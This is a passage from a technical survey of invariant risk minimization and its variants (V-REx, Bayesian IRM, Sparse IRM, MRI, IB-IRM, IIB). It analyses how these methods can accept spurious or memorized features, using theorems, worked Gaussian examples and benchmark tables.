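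V-REx did much worse when each environment had different digit images. At one intermediate strength, the model's response to the marker was still 8.8% of ERM's and its score was 0.545, even though it could recognize the digits well. A small remaining dependence on a shortcut can therefore matter when the shortcut reverses. Each environment in this version had a quarter as many images, so the experiment does not separate the effect of different images from the effect of less data.

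The loading formula is exact only for the one-feature model with these explicit penalties. For IRMv1, V-REx and larger networks, the theory applies only near zero loading. It does not cover the counterexample of Kamath and colleagues, where the model already uses colour substantially and a stronger IRMv1 penalty increases the weight on colour.

The theory also assumes that the shortcut varies between the training environments. If $\gamma=0$, as for the stamp that is equally reliable in both environments, neither penalty affects it. With several features, a matrix replaces $\gamma$, and a penalty based on it does not affect any combination whose changes cancel. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, two features had background shifts that cancelled in their sum, and a penalty using the full matrix kept this useful sum while suppressing a separate shortcut. But in the Gaussian model with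 equal variances, the changes in the fake direction $p$ also cancel, so such a penalty would keep it too. The researchers knew the matrix in advance, and they note that a finite set of training environments does not determine it without further assumptions.

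## Do non-linear models make fake invariance easier?

Non-linear models make fake invariance easier in two ways. A non-linear representation can use only invariant features on training inputs and spurious features everywhere else. Adding training environments does not prevent this unless one of them is close to the new environment. A large network can also memorize its training data, which makes the invariance penalty vanish whatever features it uses.

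### A representation that switches

In the linear model, each additional environment removes some of the possible fake solutions, until none are left. Theorem 6.1 of Rosenfeld and colleagues shows that this reasoning fails when $\Phi$ can be any function. They keep the Gaussian features but let the input be any one-to-one function of them, and prove the theorem by constructing a predictor.

For each training environment, take a ball around the spurious mean $\mu_e$ and another around $-\mu_e$, where the spurious features of the negative examples are centered. Each ball has radius $\sqrt{\epsilon\,\sigma_e^2 d_s}$ for some $\epsilon>1$. The squared distance of an example from its mean averages $\sigma_e^2d_s$ and rarely strays far from this average when $d_s$ is large, so almost every training example lies inside a ball. The representation is

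$$\Phi(x)=\begin{cases}(z_c,\,0)&\text{if } z_s \text{ lies in one of the balls,}\\ (z_c,\,z_s)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The classifier on top gives $z_c$ its optimal weights and $z_s$ the weights that ERM would choose. Inside the balls, the spurious features are replaced by zeros, so the predictor is exactly the optimal invariant predictor. Outside them, it is the ERM predictor.

With all the spurious variances equal to 1, the share of training data outside the balls is at most

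$$p=\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{d_s}{8}\min\big(\epsilon-1,\,(\epsilon-1)^2\big)\Big).$$

For $d_s=100$ and $\epsilon=2$, the radius is about 14.1 and $p$ is about 4 in a million. This is a loose upper bound, since the exact Gaussian calculation gives at most about 1 in 85 million. The penalty is of order $p^2$, and if the training means have length 10, the proof bounds it at about $3\times10^{-8}$. This penalty is stricter than the scalar version in IRMv1 because it covers the gradient with respect to every classifier weight. V-REx does no better at excluding the predictor, because error rates that differ by at most $p$ have a variance of at most $p^2/4$.

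This predictor can even achieve a lower penalized objective than the optimal invariant predictor. Suppose ERM has a lower loss than the optimal invariant predictor on the inputs outside the balls. The gain in average loss is then proportional to the share of such inputs, while the penalty is proportional to the square of that share. As $d_s$ grows, the share shrinks and the penalty shrinks faster than the gain, so for any fixed penalty weight $\lambda$ the gain eventually exceeds the weighted penalty.

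Now consider a test environment, also with variance 1, whose spurious mean is at least $(\sqrt\epsilon+\delta)\sqrt{d_s}$ away from every $\mu_e$ and every $-\mu_e$. The predictor agrees with ERM on all but a share

$$q=\frac{2E}{\sqrt\pi\,\delta}\,e^{-\delta^2}$$

of the test inputs. With five training environments and $\delta=3$, the required distance is about 44 and $q$ is about 0.02%. So the predictor is almost perfectly invariant in training and almost pure ERM in the test.

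The proof requires a larger distance than necessary. It bounds the chance that a test example lands in a ball by enclosing the ball in a half-space, so only the test distribution's variance in one direction matters. That variance is 1, but the proof uses $d_s$, here 100. With the correct variance, a distance of about 18 gives the same 0.02%.

Agreement with ERM is harmful only where ERM itself fails. For an error rate above roughly 97%, the theorem adds three conditions. First, the ERM weights must work reasonably well in each training environment:

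$$\beta_{\mathrm{ERM}}\cdot\mu_e\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,2\|\mu_e\|^2\quad\text{for some }\gamma<1.$$

Second, the test mean must reverse a combination of the training means, $\mu_{\text{test}}=-\sum_e\alpha_e\mu_e$, where the proof needs the $\alpha_e$ to be non-negative. Third, the reversed correlations must be strong enough to outweigh the invariant features:

$$\sum_e\alpha_e\|\mu_e\|^2\ \ge\ \frac{\|\mu_c\|^2/\sigma_c^2+|\beta_0|/2+\sigma_{\mathrm{ERM}}}{1-\gamma},$$

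where $\sigma_{\mathrm{ERM}}$ is the standard deviation of the ERM predictor's log-odds given the label. The error rate is then above $97.5\%-q$.

To trigger the failure, the test mean has to reverse the correlations without coming close to an exact reversal of any training environment. Flipping one of the training means would not work, because $-\mu_e$ is the center of a ball and the predictor would still use only invariant features there. For example, suppose there are five training means of length 10 at right angles to one another, equally common labels, and ten invariant features with mean 1 and variance 1. A test mean equal to $-2.2$ times the sum of the training means is about 46 units from the nearest center. With $\gamma=0.8$, the left side of the last condition is 1,100 and the right side is about 105.

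### How far the theorem reaches

Adding environments barely weakens this result. With 1,000 training environments, far above the linear threshold for 100 spurious features, the predictor still agrees with ERM on all but about 0.003% of inputs when the test mean is 54 units from every center. To prevent this, the training environments would have to cover the space of possible means. That is hopeless in 100 dimensions without further structure, because doubling the radius of a region multiplies its volume by $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments did cover the space, ERM could be expected to work just as well.

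Kamath and colleagues object that the example relies on "environments which barely overlap", so the representation can memorize the training environments. They also cite an argument by Ahuja, Wang and others that IRM can have an advantage over ERM only when the environments overlap significantly. They are right that the proof needs separation, but only between the test environment and the training environments. The training environments may overlap with one another to any degree. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, by contrast, all four possible inputs occur in every environment, so there are no unfamiliar inputs on which a representation could change its behavior.

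However, a lack of overlap is not unusual in high dimensions. With 100 features, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations in each one produces a distance of 18. The old and new distributions of any single feature would still share about 37% of their area, but the full vectors would almost never fall in the same region. Images and text have many features, so data from a new source could easily be this far away without any one feature looking extreme.

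Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*. The constructed function jumps at the edge of each ball, and they doubt that it represents the neural networks used in practice. But the jump isn't essential. The representation could introduce the spurious features gradually between radius 14.1 and radius 15. The distance to the test environment would be slightly larger, but the bounds would otherwise hardly change.

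A more important limitation is that the theorem proves such a predictor exists but doesn't show that gradient training finds it. In the example, a training set of 50,000 would probably contain no examples outside the balls. The IRM objective on that sample would then be the same whether the network used spurious features there or ignored them. The trained network's behavior on distant inputs would depend on its architecture and optimizer, which the theorem does not cover. The theorem rules out a guarantee from the objective alone, but it doesn't predict how often networks will fail.

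### When a network memorizes its training data

The second problem arises without any special construction, whenever a network has zero loss on every training example. Because the loss cannot be negative, the network's classifier is optimal for its representation in every environment, so the network passes the environment test on the training sample. Lin and colleagues use this to prove that every such network solves the IRM problem, whether or not it uses spurious features. If the loss is differentiable, the network also minimizes the IRMv1 objective for every $\lambda$, because the loss and the gradient are both zero.

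With logistic loss, a network can approach zero loss but never reach it. The conclusion still holds approximately, because Yoshida and Slavakis's bound implies that the penalty approaches zero as the loss does.

*Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) shows the same effect in linear regression. If the spurious and random features outnumber the training examples from all environments combined, a model can fit every label exactly without using any invariant features, no matter how many environments there are or how diverse they are. For instance, with 100 examples from each of two environments, 200 linearly independent noise features are enough.

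Fresh data can reveal memorization, unlike the fake invariance described so far. A memorizing network passes the test on the examples it has already seen, but on new examples from the same environments its loss is usually higher and its penalty need not be small. The fake direction $p\cdot z_s$ and the switching representation would pass on new examples too. So would a shortcut that predicts the label perfectly in every training environment, since the network could use it to reach zero loss without memorizing anything.

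Lin and colleagues looked for the effect in three-layer networks on Colored MNIST. They first trained with ordinary ERM and measured the invariance penalty without optimizing it. The penalty rose as the network learned to use colour, then fell to zero as it began to memorize the images. At the end of training, changing the colour still changed the prediction for 60–70% of the test images. The penalty vanished sooner in wider networks and with less training data. When they trained with IRMv1, V-REx or InvRat, the penalty again fell to zero, and colour still affected 20–40% of the predictions.

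### Bayesian IRM

Lin and colleagues proposed Bayesian IRM as a remedy. Standard IRM compares single best-fitting classifiers, which can be unreliable when data are scarce. Bayesian IRM instead estimates a probability distribution over classifiers given the features the network currently extracts, once for the pooled data and once for each environment. The penalty measures how much better each environment's own distribution predicts that environment's labels than the pooled distribution does. If the features are invariant and the data are plentiful, the distributions nearly coincide and the penalty is close to zero.

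To reduce computation, the method treats only the final classifier this way and approximates each distribution with a Gaussian. It gets each environment's distribution by moving the mean of the pooled distribution a single gradient step. Training took 1.5 times as long as with IRMv1 for the small network and 1.1 times for ResNet-18.

The table gives test accuracy on Colored MNIST, with colour reversed in the test environment. The last column is for ERM trained on images without the spurious colour.

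| Training images | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | Bayesian IRM | ERM without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10.8% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| 20,000 | 13.6% | 58.7% | 63.4% | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| 10,000 | 18.2% | 35.6% | 43.2% | 66.4% | 67.0% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 26.2% | 32.6% | 60.0% | 64.2% |

With 50,000 images, the three invariance methods have similar accuracy. With 10,000, IRMv1 loses about half its accuracy, while Bayesian IRM stays within a point of the model trained without colour. Increasing the network's width from 64 to 1,024 with 10,000 images lowers V-REx's accuracy from 55.2% to 32.4%, but Bayesian IRM's only from 67.4% to 63.5%.

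Training accuracy supports the memorization account. A quarter of the labels are wrong, and a rule that uses only digit and colour can correctly label at most about 85% of the training images. Without weight decay, IRMv1 reached 95.2% accuracy on 10,000 training images but 21.8% on the test set, so it must have memorized many individual labels. Stronger weight decay and early stopping raised test accuracy to 50.7% at best, so ordinary protection against overfitting helps but does not replace the Bayesian penalty.

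Memorization cannot explain all of the evidence. Lin and colleagues also tested a linear regression with two invariant and two spurious features. When they cut the training set from 5,000 examples to 500, IRMv1's squared error in the test environment rose from 2.15 to 13.75, while Bayesian IRM's rose from 1.82 to 3.86. A linear model with four features cannot memorize 500 noisy labels. The likely cause is that random variation makes the penalty a poor measure of invariance in small samples, and averaging over many classifiers reduces this problem as well as memorization.

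Bayesian IRM can correct for too little data but not for too few environments. As the sample grows, each environment's distribution over classifiers concentrates on the best classifier for that environment. In the linear Gaussian model, the best classifier for the fake direction is the same in every training environment, so there would be no disagreement to penalize.

### Sparse IRM

Zhou and colleagues tried to limit what the network can store. Sparse IRM gives each weight in the representation an on-or-off mask and caps the expected number of active weights throughout training. They reason that spurious and random features usually far outnumber invariant ones, so a small enough subnetwork cannot hold them all and has to rely on the invariant features to lower the loss. They argue that pruning a network after ordinary training is less reliable, because by then it may already have lost the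 invariant features.

They varied the width of a network with three hidden layers, trained on 50,000 Colored MNIST images. The table gives test accuracy, and the last three columns all use the IRMv1 penalty.

| Width of hidden layers | ERM | IRMv1 | IRMv1, pruned after training | Sparse IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 14.9% | 59.8% | 62.0% | 63.5% |
| 160 | 20.2% | 68.5% | 68.3% | 70.0% |
| 390 | 22.4% | 63.2% | 69.2% | 72.5% |
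| 640 | 22.6% | 60.2% | 69.3% | 73.6% |

As the network widens, IRMv1 improves at first and then declines, whereas Sparse IRM keeps improving. Sparsity without an invariance penalty helps little, reaching only 23.5% at the largest width.

Zhou and colleagues checked whether the learned representation still contained colour by training a second network to predict colour from it, using images in which colour was unrelated to the label. This network was right 89.2% of the time for IRMv1, 83.4% for the network pruned after training and 50.0%, no better than guessing, for Sparse IRM. The first two figures don't measure reliance on colour, because a representation can contain colour without the classifier using it. The Sparse IRM result is stronger evidence that the classifier doesn't rely on colour, since it cannot use information missing from the representation.

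The results for ResNet-18 were less consistent. On a data set of objects with coloured backgrounds, IRMv1 reached 72.5%, Bayesian IRM 78.1% and Sparse IRM 87.4%, close to the 87.9% of a model trained without the spurious backgrounds. Another data set joined each photograph to a handwritten digit as the shortcut. There, IRMv1 reached 51.3%, Bayesian IRM 59.3% and Sparse IRM 63.9%, about 20 points below the 83.7% of a model trained without the shortcut.

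A cap on features does not prevent fake invariance in general. A single reliable shortcut, such as the stamp in the corner of an image, needs few features. The fake direction in the Gaussian model also needs few, generally only two spurious features when there are two environments.

Zhou and colleagues also proved, for their linear model, that the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. In 2025, Du and Banerjee, in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, reported that Zhou and colleagues had confused quantities measured on the sample with quantities for the whole distribution in this proof. Du and Banerjee's corrected analysis keeps the logarithm but adds a polynomial dependence on the number of invariant features. They also point out that the earlier theorem concerns a model that selects a few features,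 while the earlier experiments removed weights inside the network and left the last layer fully connected.

### Pretrained networks and later tests

Du and Banerjee apply sparsity only to the last layer. One of their algorithms, iterative hard thresholding, alternates a gradient step with a step that keeps a fixed number of the largest weights and sets the rest to zero. This avoids searching every subset of features, of which there are about 17 trillion when choosing 10 features from 100. It also works on top of a pretrained network without retraining it. Du and Banerjee report better results than earlier IRM methods, including Sparse IRM.

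Freezing the network prevents the learner from building a new switching representation during training, but it also requires the pretrained features to be suitable already. The analysis assumes that each output of the network is either invariant, spurious or random. If one output mixes an animal's shape with its background, selecting outputs cannot separate the two. The learner is also back in the linear setting, where a combination of spurious outputs can pass the environment test if there are too few environments. Pretraining therefore reduces how much the learner has to learn from the environments, but it doesn't make the kept features invariant.

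Fine-tuning an entire large pretrained model brings back the memorization problem whenever the model can fit its training set almost perfectly, which is easiest when the set is small. The argument is weaker when the model sees each example only once and its training loss stays well above zero.

The gains from Bayesian IRM were smaller when Yoshida and Slavakis tested it with ResNet-18 in 2025. It reached 66.5% on Colored MNIST, about two points ahead of IRMv1, and averaged 68.8% across the four image data sets, about half a point ahead. On PACS, it reached 76.3%, slightly below ERM. On VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, it reached 56.7%, below both IRMv1 at 58.4% and ERM at 57.7%.

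Yoshida and Slavakis also measured calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On Colored MNIST, the average gap between the two was 57.9 percentage points for ERM, 10.4 for IRMv1 and 10.1 for Bayesian IRM. On PACS, the gaps were 12.8, 14.7 and 12.9 points. The invariance methods did much better than ERM in both accuracy and calibration on datasets where the researchers had built in a shortcut that reverses, but had almost no advantage on PACS, where the environments differ mainly in style.

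## Do other invariance objectives remove the fake features?

Other invariance objectives are not guaranteed to remove the fake features. When there are no more training environments than spurious features, V-REx and a newer "reciprocal" objective are each satisfied by a different combination of spurious features. Methods that limit the information or entropy in a representation can remove spurious features that add nothing to the prediction. But the fake features in the Gaussian model improve the prediction, and they need not add more information or entropy to the representation than the invariant ones.

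### Equal risks

V-REx penalizes unequal risks, so it penalizes the direction $p$ in the worked example. In two corollaries, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct fake features that incur no such penalty.

Corollary E.1 assumes that $E\le d_s$, that the spurious means are linearly independent, and that the spurious variance is the same in every environment. Then $p\cdot z_s$ has the same distribution given the label in every training environment, and so does the pair $[z_c,\,p\cdot z_s]$. The best classifier on the pair therefore has the same risk in every training environment, so its variance penalty is zero. It also predicts better than the best classifier on $z_c$ alone, so its V-REx objective is lower than that of the optimal invariant predictor for every penalty weight.

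Corollary E.2 allows the variances to differ. It uses a unit vector $s$ for which

$$s\cdot\mu_e=\sigma_e k\quad\text{in every training environment } e,$$

where $k$ is a fixed number. For a positive label, $s\cdot z_s$ has mean $\sigma_e k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_e$. The ratio is $k$ everywhere, so taking the sign of $s\cdot z_s$ gives the error rate $F(-k)$ everywhere, and the variance of the 0-1 risk is zero. This predictor uses no invariant features, yet its V-REx objective is lower than that of the optimal invariant predictor, again for every penalty weight, if

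$$k>\frac{\|\mu_c\|}{\sigma_c}+\frac{|\beta_0|}{2\,\|\mu_c\|/\sigma_c}.$$

In the worked example, the means are $(2,0)$ and $(1,2)$ and the variances are 1 and 2. The conditions are $2s_1=k$ and $s_1+2s_2=\sqrt2\,k$, so $s/k=(0.5,\,0.457)$. This vector has length 0.677 and $s$ has length 1, so $k=1.476$ and $s=(0.738,\,0.675)$. With an invariant feature of mean 1 and variance 1, the inequality holds unless one label makes up more than about 72% of the data.

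The corollary concerns a purely spurious predictor, but a mixed predictor does even better. The accuracies in the table are for equally common labels, and "reversed" indicates that the means of the spurious features change sign.

| Predictor | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | 1, reversed | 2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| $s\cdot z_s$ | 93.0% | 93.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
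| $2z_c+2.5\,(s\cdot z_s)$ | 96.2% | 96.2% | 29.9% | 21.4% |

Using logistic loss instead of the error rate does not help in this example. The best weight on $s\cdot z_s$ is 2.95 in environment 1 and 2.09 in environment 2. The loss is lower in environment 1 at 2.95 and lower in environment 2 at 2.09, so the two losses must be equal at a weight in between, which is about 2.5. At that weight, $s\cdot z_s$ alone has a loss of about 0.18 in both environments, half the invariant feature's 0.36. The mixed predictor in the table lowers both losses to about 0.10.

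Rosenfeld and colleagues repeated their simulations with the new equation. The purely spurious predictor kept its advantage up to about the same number of environments as under IRM.

The two optimal weights for $s\cdot z_s$ differ, so it fails IRM's test, just as $p\cdot z_s$ fails V-REx's. A learner could require both tests to pass. Suppose the prediction is $u=a\cdot z_c+b\cdot z_s$ and its optimal weight is 1 in every environment. Then its mean is half its variance, and its risk depends only on that variance, $\|a\|^2\sigma_c^2+\|b\|^2\sigma_e^2$. V-REx's test requires equal risks, so $\|b\|^2\sigma_e^2$ must be the same in every environment, and $b$ must be zero if any two environments have different $\sigma_e^2$. Two environments can therefore be enough for the combined test. This argument assumes that the spurious noise has the same variance in every direction. If $\sigma_e^2$ is the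 same in every environment, Corollary E.1 applies and $p\cdot z_s$ passes both tests.

### Equal average outputs

Dongsung Huh and Avinash Baidya propose another comparison in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*. IRM requires the average label for each output to be the same in every environment. Their objective, MRI (for "mirror-reflected IRM"), reverses the roles and requires the average output for each label to be the same. The practical version, MRI-v1, asks only that

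$$\mathbb{E}_e[Y f(X)]=\mathbb{E}_{e'}[Y f(X)]$$

for every two training environments, where $f(X)$ is the predictor's output.

For a linear predictor, MRI-v1's constraint is linear in the weights. IRMv1's is quadratic, which allows the extra solutions in Kamath and colleagues' counterexample. In that counterexample, the prediction is $w_1X_1+w_2X_2$, and colour's correlation with the label is 0.6 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. MRI-v1 requires $0.8w_1+0.6w_2=0.8w_1+0.5w_2$, so $w_2=0$, and minimizing the loss gives the correct predictor $0.8X_1$.

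The number of environments still matters. In the Gaussian model, the spurious weights $b$ must satisfy $b\cdot\mu_e=b\cdot\mu_{e'}$ for every pair of environments. Huh and Baidya prove that with more than $d_s$ environments in general position, only $b=0$ does. With $d_s$ or fewer, a nonzero $b$ can be perpendicular to every difference between two means. In the worked example the difference is $(1,-2)$, so the combination $2z_{s,1}+z_{s,2}$ satisfies the MRI-v1 constraint. This combination is 96.3% accurate in environment 1 and 89.7% accurate in environment 2, but its accuracy falls to 3.7% and 10.3% when the means reverse.

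A third environment with mean $(0,1)$ excludes this combination. IRM can still select a mixed feature in that three-environment example if the invariant feature is strong enough, so MRI-v1 has an advantage just above the threshold. However, MRI-v1 assumes that the label frequencies and the distribution of the invariant features are the same in every environment, whereas IRM's full test allows both to change.

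Huh and Baidya tested both objectives on images made of a coarse wave pattern, which was the invariant feature, and a fine one, which was spurious. Test accuracy was 50% for ERM, 52% for IRMv1 and 85% for MRI-v1, compared with 86% for a model trained without the spurious correlation. IRMv1 did poorly partly because its optimization often produced a model that output zero for every input. A method that enforces constraints without needing a very large penalty raised IRMv1's accuracy to 77%.

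On a version of Colored MNIST with 10% digit errors, IRMv1 reached 91% test accuracy and MRI-v1 reached 90% with the same optimizer. However, IRMv1 had a test loss of 0.47, compared with 0.29 for MRI-v1, so IRMv1 still depended on colour in a way that its accuracy didn't show. Neither objective did significantly better than ERM on VLCS or Terra Incognita, a collection of wildlife photographs from different locations.

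### When the invariant features contain everything

IRM can also fail for a reason that adding environments won't fix. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) explains this by distinguishing two kinds of problem. Invariant features are fully informative if they contain all the information about the label that the input contains, and partially informative if the spurious features add some. In most photographs labelled by people, the invariant features are fully informative, because the animal's shape determines whether someone writes "cow" and the pasture adds nothing once the shape is known. They are only partially informative in the Gaussian model and in Colored MNIST, with its flipped labels.

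Suppose the label equals an invariant bit, and a spurious bit agrees with it 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another. A classifier gives the invariant bit a weight of 1 and the spurious bit a weight of 0.5, and predicts 1 when the sum is at least 0.75. It classifies all four possible inputs correctly, so under 0-1 loss it is optimal in every such environment, however many there are. If the spurious feature later takes the value 2, the classifier wrongly predicts 1 when the invariant bit is 0.

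The error comes from the classifier's behavior at values that never occurred in training, which makes it different from the failure that $p\cdot z_s$ causes. The mean label given both bits depends only on the invariant bit, so it really is the same everywhere.

Ahuja and colleagues therefore consider which values the features can take. Support overlap for the invariant features means that every value of $z_c$ in a new environment also occurs in some training environment, although its frequency may differ. Support overlap for the spurious features is defined analogously. In their linear model, the label depends on which side of a hyperplane $z_c$ lies, and random noise flips the label with probability $q<\tfrac12$.

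Their Theorem 2 shows that every deterministic algorithm fails in some environment if the training values of $z_c$ are bounded and leave a gap around the hyperplane, and new environments may contain any values of $z_c$. A slightly tilted hyperplane through the same gap would have produced identical training data, so no algorithm can tell which one is correct. All the data in a new environment can lie in the region where the two hyperplanes give different labels. Linear regression avoids this problem because enough data determine the coefficients exactly.

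When the supports of the invariant features overlap, ERM and IRM both succeed if the supports of the spurious features overlap too, even when the learned classifiers use spurious features. If the supports of the spurious features do not overlap, both methods fail.

Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that overlap of the invariant features can be replaced by a weaker assumption, that any linear classifier of $z_c$ that is best on the training data is also best in the new environment. The weaker assumption also holds when the new values lie outside the old range but on the correct side of every candidate hyperplane. But it is harder to check because it refers to performance in the new environment.

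### What an entropy penalty adds

The repair that Ahuja and colleagues propose borrows from the information bottleneck, the principle of compressing the input as far as possible while keeping what predicts the label. Their method, IB-IRM, chooses the predictor whose output has the lowest entropy among those that pass the environment test and have an average risk below a threshold $r$:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}}h_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1E\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\le r\ \text{ and the environment test.}$$

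Here $h_e$ is the entropy of the output in environment $e$. IB-ERM is the same method without the environment test.

In the two-bit problem, keeping both bits costs 1.47 bits of entropy when they agree 90% of the time, while keeping either one costs 1 bit. Only the invariant bit gives zero error at that price. Theorem 4 extends this to spurious features of the form

$$z_s=Az_c+W,$$

where $A$ is a fixed matrix and $W$ is bounded noise with mean zero. A classifier that uses $z_s$ passes some of this noise into its output. Replacing the noise with its mean lowers the entropy and creates no errors. If a linear classifier is correct for every value of the noise, it is also correct at their average. IB-IRM and IB-ERM therefore remove the spurious features here, with no overlap assumption for those features.

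The penalty also speeds up training. Without it, gradient descent on the two-bit problem would eventually remove the spurious weight, but slowly. With 90% agreement and a penalty weight of 0.58, training with the entropy penalty reduces the ratio of spurious to invariant weight to 0.001, while ordinary training for the same time leaves the ratio at 0.09 or higher.

The guarantee for partially informative features (Theorem 4) covers linear regression with more than $2d$ environments, where $d$ is the input dimension. IRM alone succeeds under the same conditions. The guarantee does not cover settings with too few environments, where fake features like $p\cdot z_s$ exist.

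### Does the entropy penalty reject the fake feature?

The pair $[z_c,\,p\cdot z_s]$ is larger than $z_c$, so an entropy penalty does penalize it more. But the pair also has a lower risk, and when the penalty forces the learner to discard information, nothing ensures that it discards the spurious part.

Take the two environments with means $(2,0)$ and $(1,2)$ again, but with a variance of 1 in both. The fake direction is now $p=(0.894,\,0.447)$, and for a positive label $p\cdot z_s$ has mean 1.789 and variance 1. With an invariant feature of mean 1 and variance 1, the optimal invariant predictor has log-odds $2z_c$, with mean 2 and variance 4. Compare this with

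$$u=-1.048\,z_c+1.704\,(p\cdot z_s).$$

For a positive label, $u$ also has mean 2 and variance 4 in both environments. It passes the environment test with the same risk and entropy as the optimal invariant predictor, although it gives the invariant feature the wrong sign. If the spurious means reverse, its accuracy falls from 84.1% to 2.0%.

This tie arises because, for a linear predictor that passes the test in this model, the mean of the output is half its variance, so the variance determines both the risk and the entropy. The entropy penalty controls how much information the output carries about the label, but not which features supply it. If the threshold $r$ is below the risk of the optimal invariant predictor, only predictors that use spurious features qualify. Choosing $r$ by performance on the training environments makes such a low threshold likely.

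In practice, Ahuja and colleagues replace the entropy with the variance of the output, which they multiply by a weight and add to the IRMv1 objective. This variance is about 87 for the best classifier on the pair and 8 for the optimal invariant predictor. A strong penalty would therefore rule out the full fake solution but leave the tie with $u$.

Minimizing entropy can even favor the spurious features. Ahuja and colleagues give an example in which two invariant bits together determine the label, apart from noise, and a single spurious bit predicts it better. The bottleneck alone would keep the spurious bit, and only the environment test excludes it, because the bit's reliability varies across the training environments. If its reliability didn't vary, neither part of the objective would remove it.

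Deng and Jia prove a theorem about this weakness. In one of their examples, the invariant feature is equally likely to be $-4$, $-3$, $-2$, 2, 3 or 4, and its sign determines the label. The spurious feature has the same sign as the label in both training environments, with values of 1 or $-1$ in one and 0.5 or $-0.5$ in the other. It therefore predicts the label perfectly, and its entropy is only 1 bit, compared with 2.58 for the invariant feature. So IB-IRM selects the spurious feature, and every prediction is wrong in a new environment where its sign is reversed. In general, IB-IRM fails when a hyperplane separates the spurious features of the two labels across all the training environments and these features have lower entropy than the invariant ones. Deng and Jia argue that such separation is likely in high dimensions, for instance when there are fewer than $d_s/2$ environments and the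 label determines the spurious features up to noise.

In their remedy, the learner extracts low-entropy features and creates two artificial examples by setting those features to a very high and a very low value while leaving the rest of the input unchanged. A person then labels both examples. If the person gives both the same label, the learner removes those features and starts again. This works even with one environment and would expose $p\cdot z_s$ if the learner extracted it alone, but not a weighted sum of $p\cdot z_s$ and $z_c$, because changing that sum also changes the invariant feature and therefore the person's label.

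On a Colored MNIST task with 10,000 images per environment, the method reached 60.0% accuracy, against 43.8% for IB-IRM, 20.4% for IRM and 9.9% for ERM.

The experimental results of Ahuja and colleagues broadly agree with their theory. The table gives test accuracy. In the ten-colour digits data set, each digit has its own matching colour, but the test colours are random. Ahuja and colleagues classify every data set except Colored MNIST as fully informative.

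| Data set | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-colour digits | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Colored MNIST | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

Adding the entropy penalty to ERM raises accuracy on all four data sets. The largest gain is on Colored MNIST, but accuracy there is still no better than guessing between the two labels. Adding the penalty to IRM raises accuracy on the ten-colour digits and COCO but makes almost no difference on Colored MNIST or Terra Incognita. In one artificial classification task with fully informative features and six environments, IRM with the entropy penalty (IB-IRM) had an error of 43%, compared with 2% for ERM with the same penalty (IB-ERM).

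*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) reports empirical support for the bottleneck. It explains the result with Ahuja and colleagues' proof that minimizing entropy discards spurious features, but that proof depends on the assumptions above.

### Limiting information about the input

Li and colleagues aim directly at pseudo-invariant features. They describe the same pair $[z_c,\,\Phi(z_s)]$ that Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed and propose to remove its spurious part with the invariant information bottleneck (IIB):

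$$\max_\Phi\ I(Y;\Phi(X))-\lambda\,I(Y;e\mid\Phi(X))-\beta\,I(X;\Phi(X)).$$

The first two terms are InvRat's objective with the constraint replaced by a penalty. The third penalizes information about the input. Adding a feature can never reduce this information, so Li and colleagues reason that the penalty should favor $z_c$ alone over the pair.

They support this with an example in which the classifier may use only one of four features: an invariant feature, a pseudo-invariant feature, an ordinary spurious feature that fails the environment test, and a spurious shortcut that simplifies the decision boundary. They conclude that the classifier must use the invariant feature, because the pseudo-invariant feature and the shortcut cannot minimize the training risk. But this assumes the invariant feature is the best single predictor, and Theorem 5.3 of Rosenfeld and colleagues describes cases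 in which a fake feature predicts better.

In both training environments, the digit is wrong 25% of the time and the stamp in the corner of the image is wrong 10% of the time, so every choice in the table passes the environment test and the second term is zero.

| Features kept | Information about the label | Information about the input |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | 0.189 bits | 1 bit |
| Stamp | 0.531 bits | 1 bit |
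| Both | 0.601 bits | 1.881 bits |

When $\beta$ is below about 0.08, keeping both features scores highest of these three options. Above that, keeping only the stamp scores higher, and above 0.53, keeping neither feature scores higher still. Keeping only the digit is never best, because it scores below keeping only the stamp at every $\beta$. The penalty works only if the fake feature uses more information relative to what it contributes than the invariant feature does.

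Li and colleagues left the theory for future work. Chen and colleagues later proved, in their own causal model, that limiting $I(X;\Phi(X))$ is not guaranteed to remove the fake features.

On the ten-colour digits, IIB reached 74.2% accuracy, compared with 71.8% for IB-IRM and 58.0% for IRM. The baselines are uncertain, because Li and colleagues give ERM's accuracy as 11.2% but Ahuja and colleagues give 60.3% for what should be the same task. On photographs with coloured lines added as a shortcut, IIB reached 71.0% and ERM 65.6%. For the tests that remove one term from IIB, the IIB paper lists identical accuracies and error margins in both experiments, probably through a copying error, so these tests are hard to interpret. Across seven standard data sets, IIB averaged 64.9% and ERM 63.2%.

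### Conditional entropy

Nguyen and colleagues prove that their penalty removes what they call spurious invariant features. To the IRMv1 objective they add the term $\beta H(\Phi(X)\mid Y)$, which penalizes variation in the representation among inputs with the same label. Since $H(\Phi(X)\mid Y)=H(\Phi(X))-I(\Phi(X);Y)$, the penalty puts equal weight on compressing the representation and making it predictive of the label.

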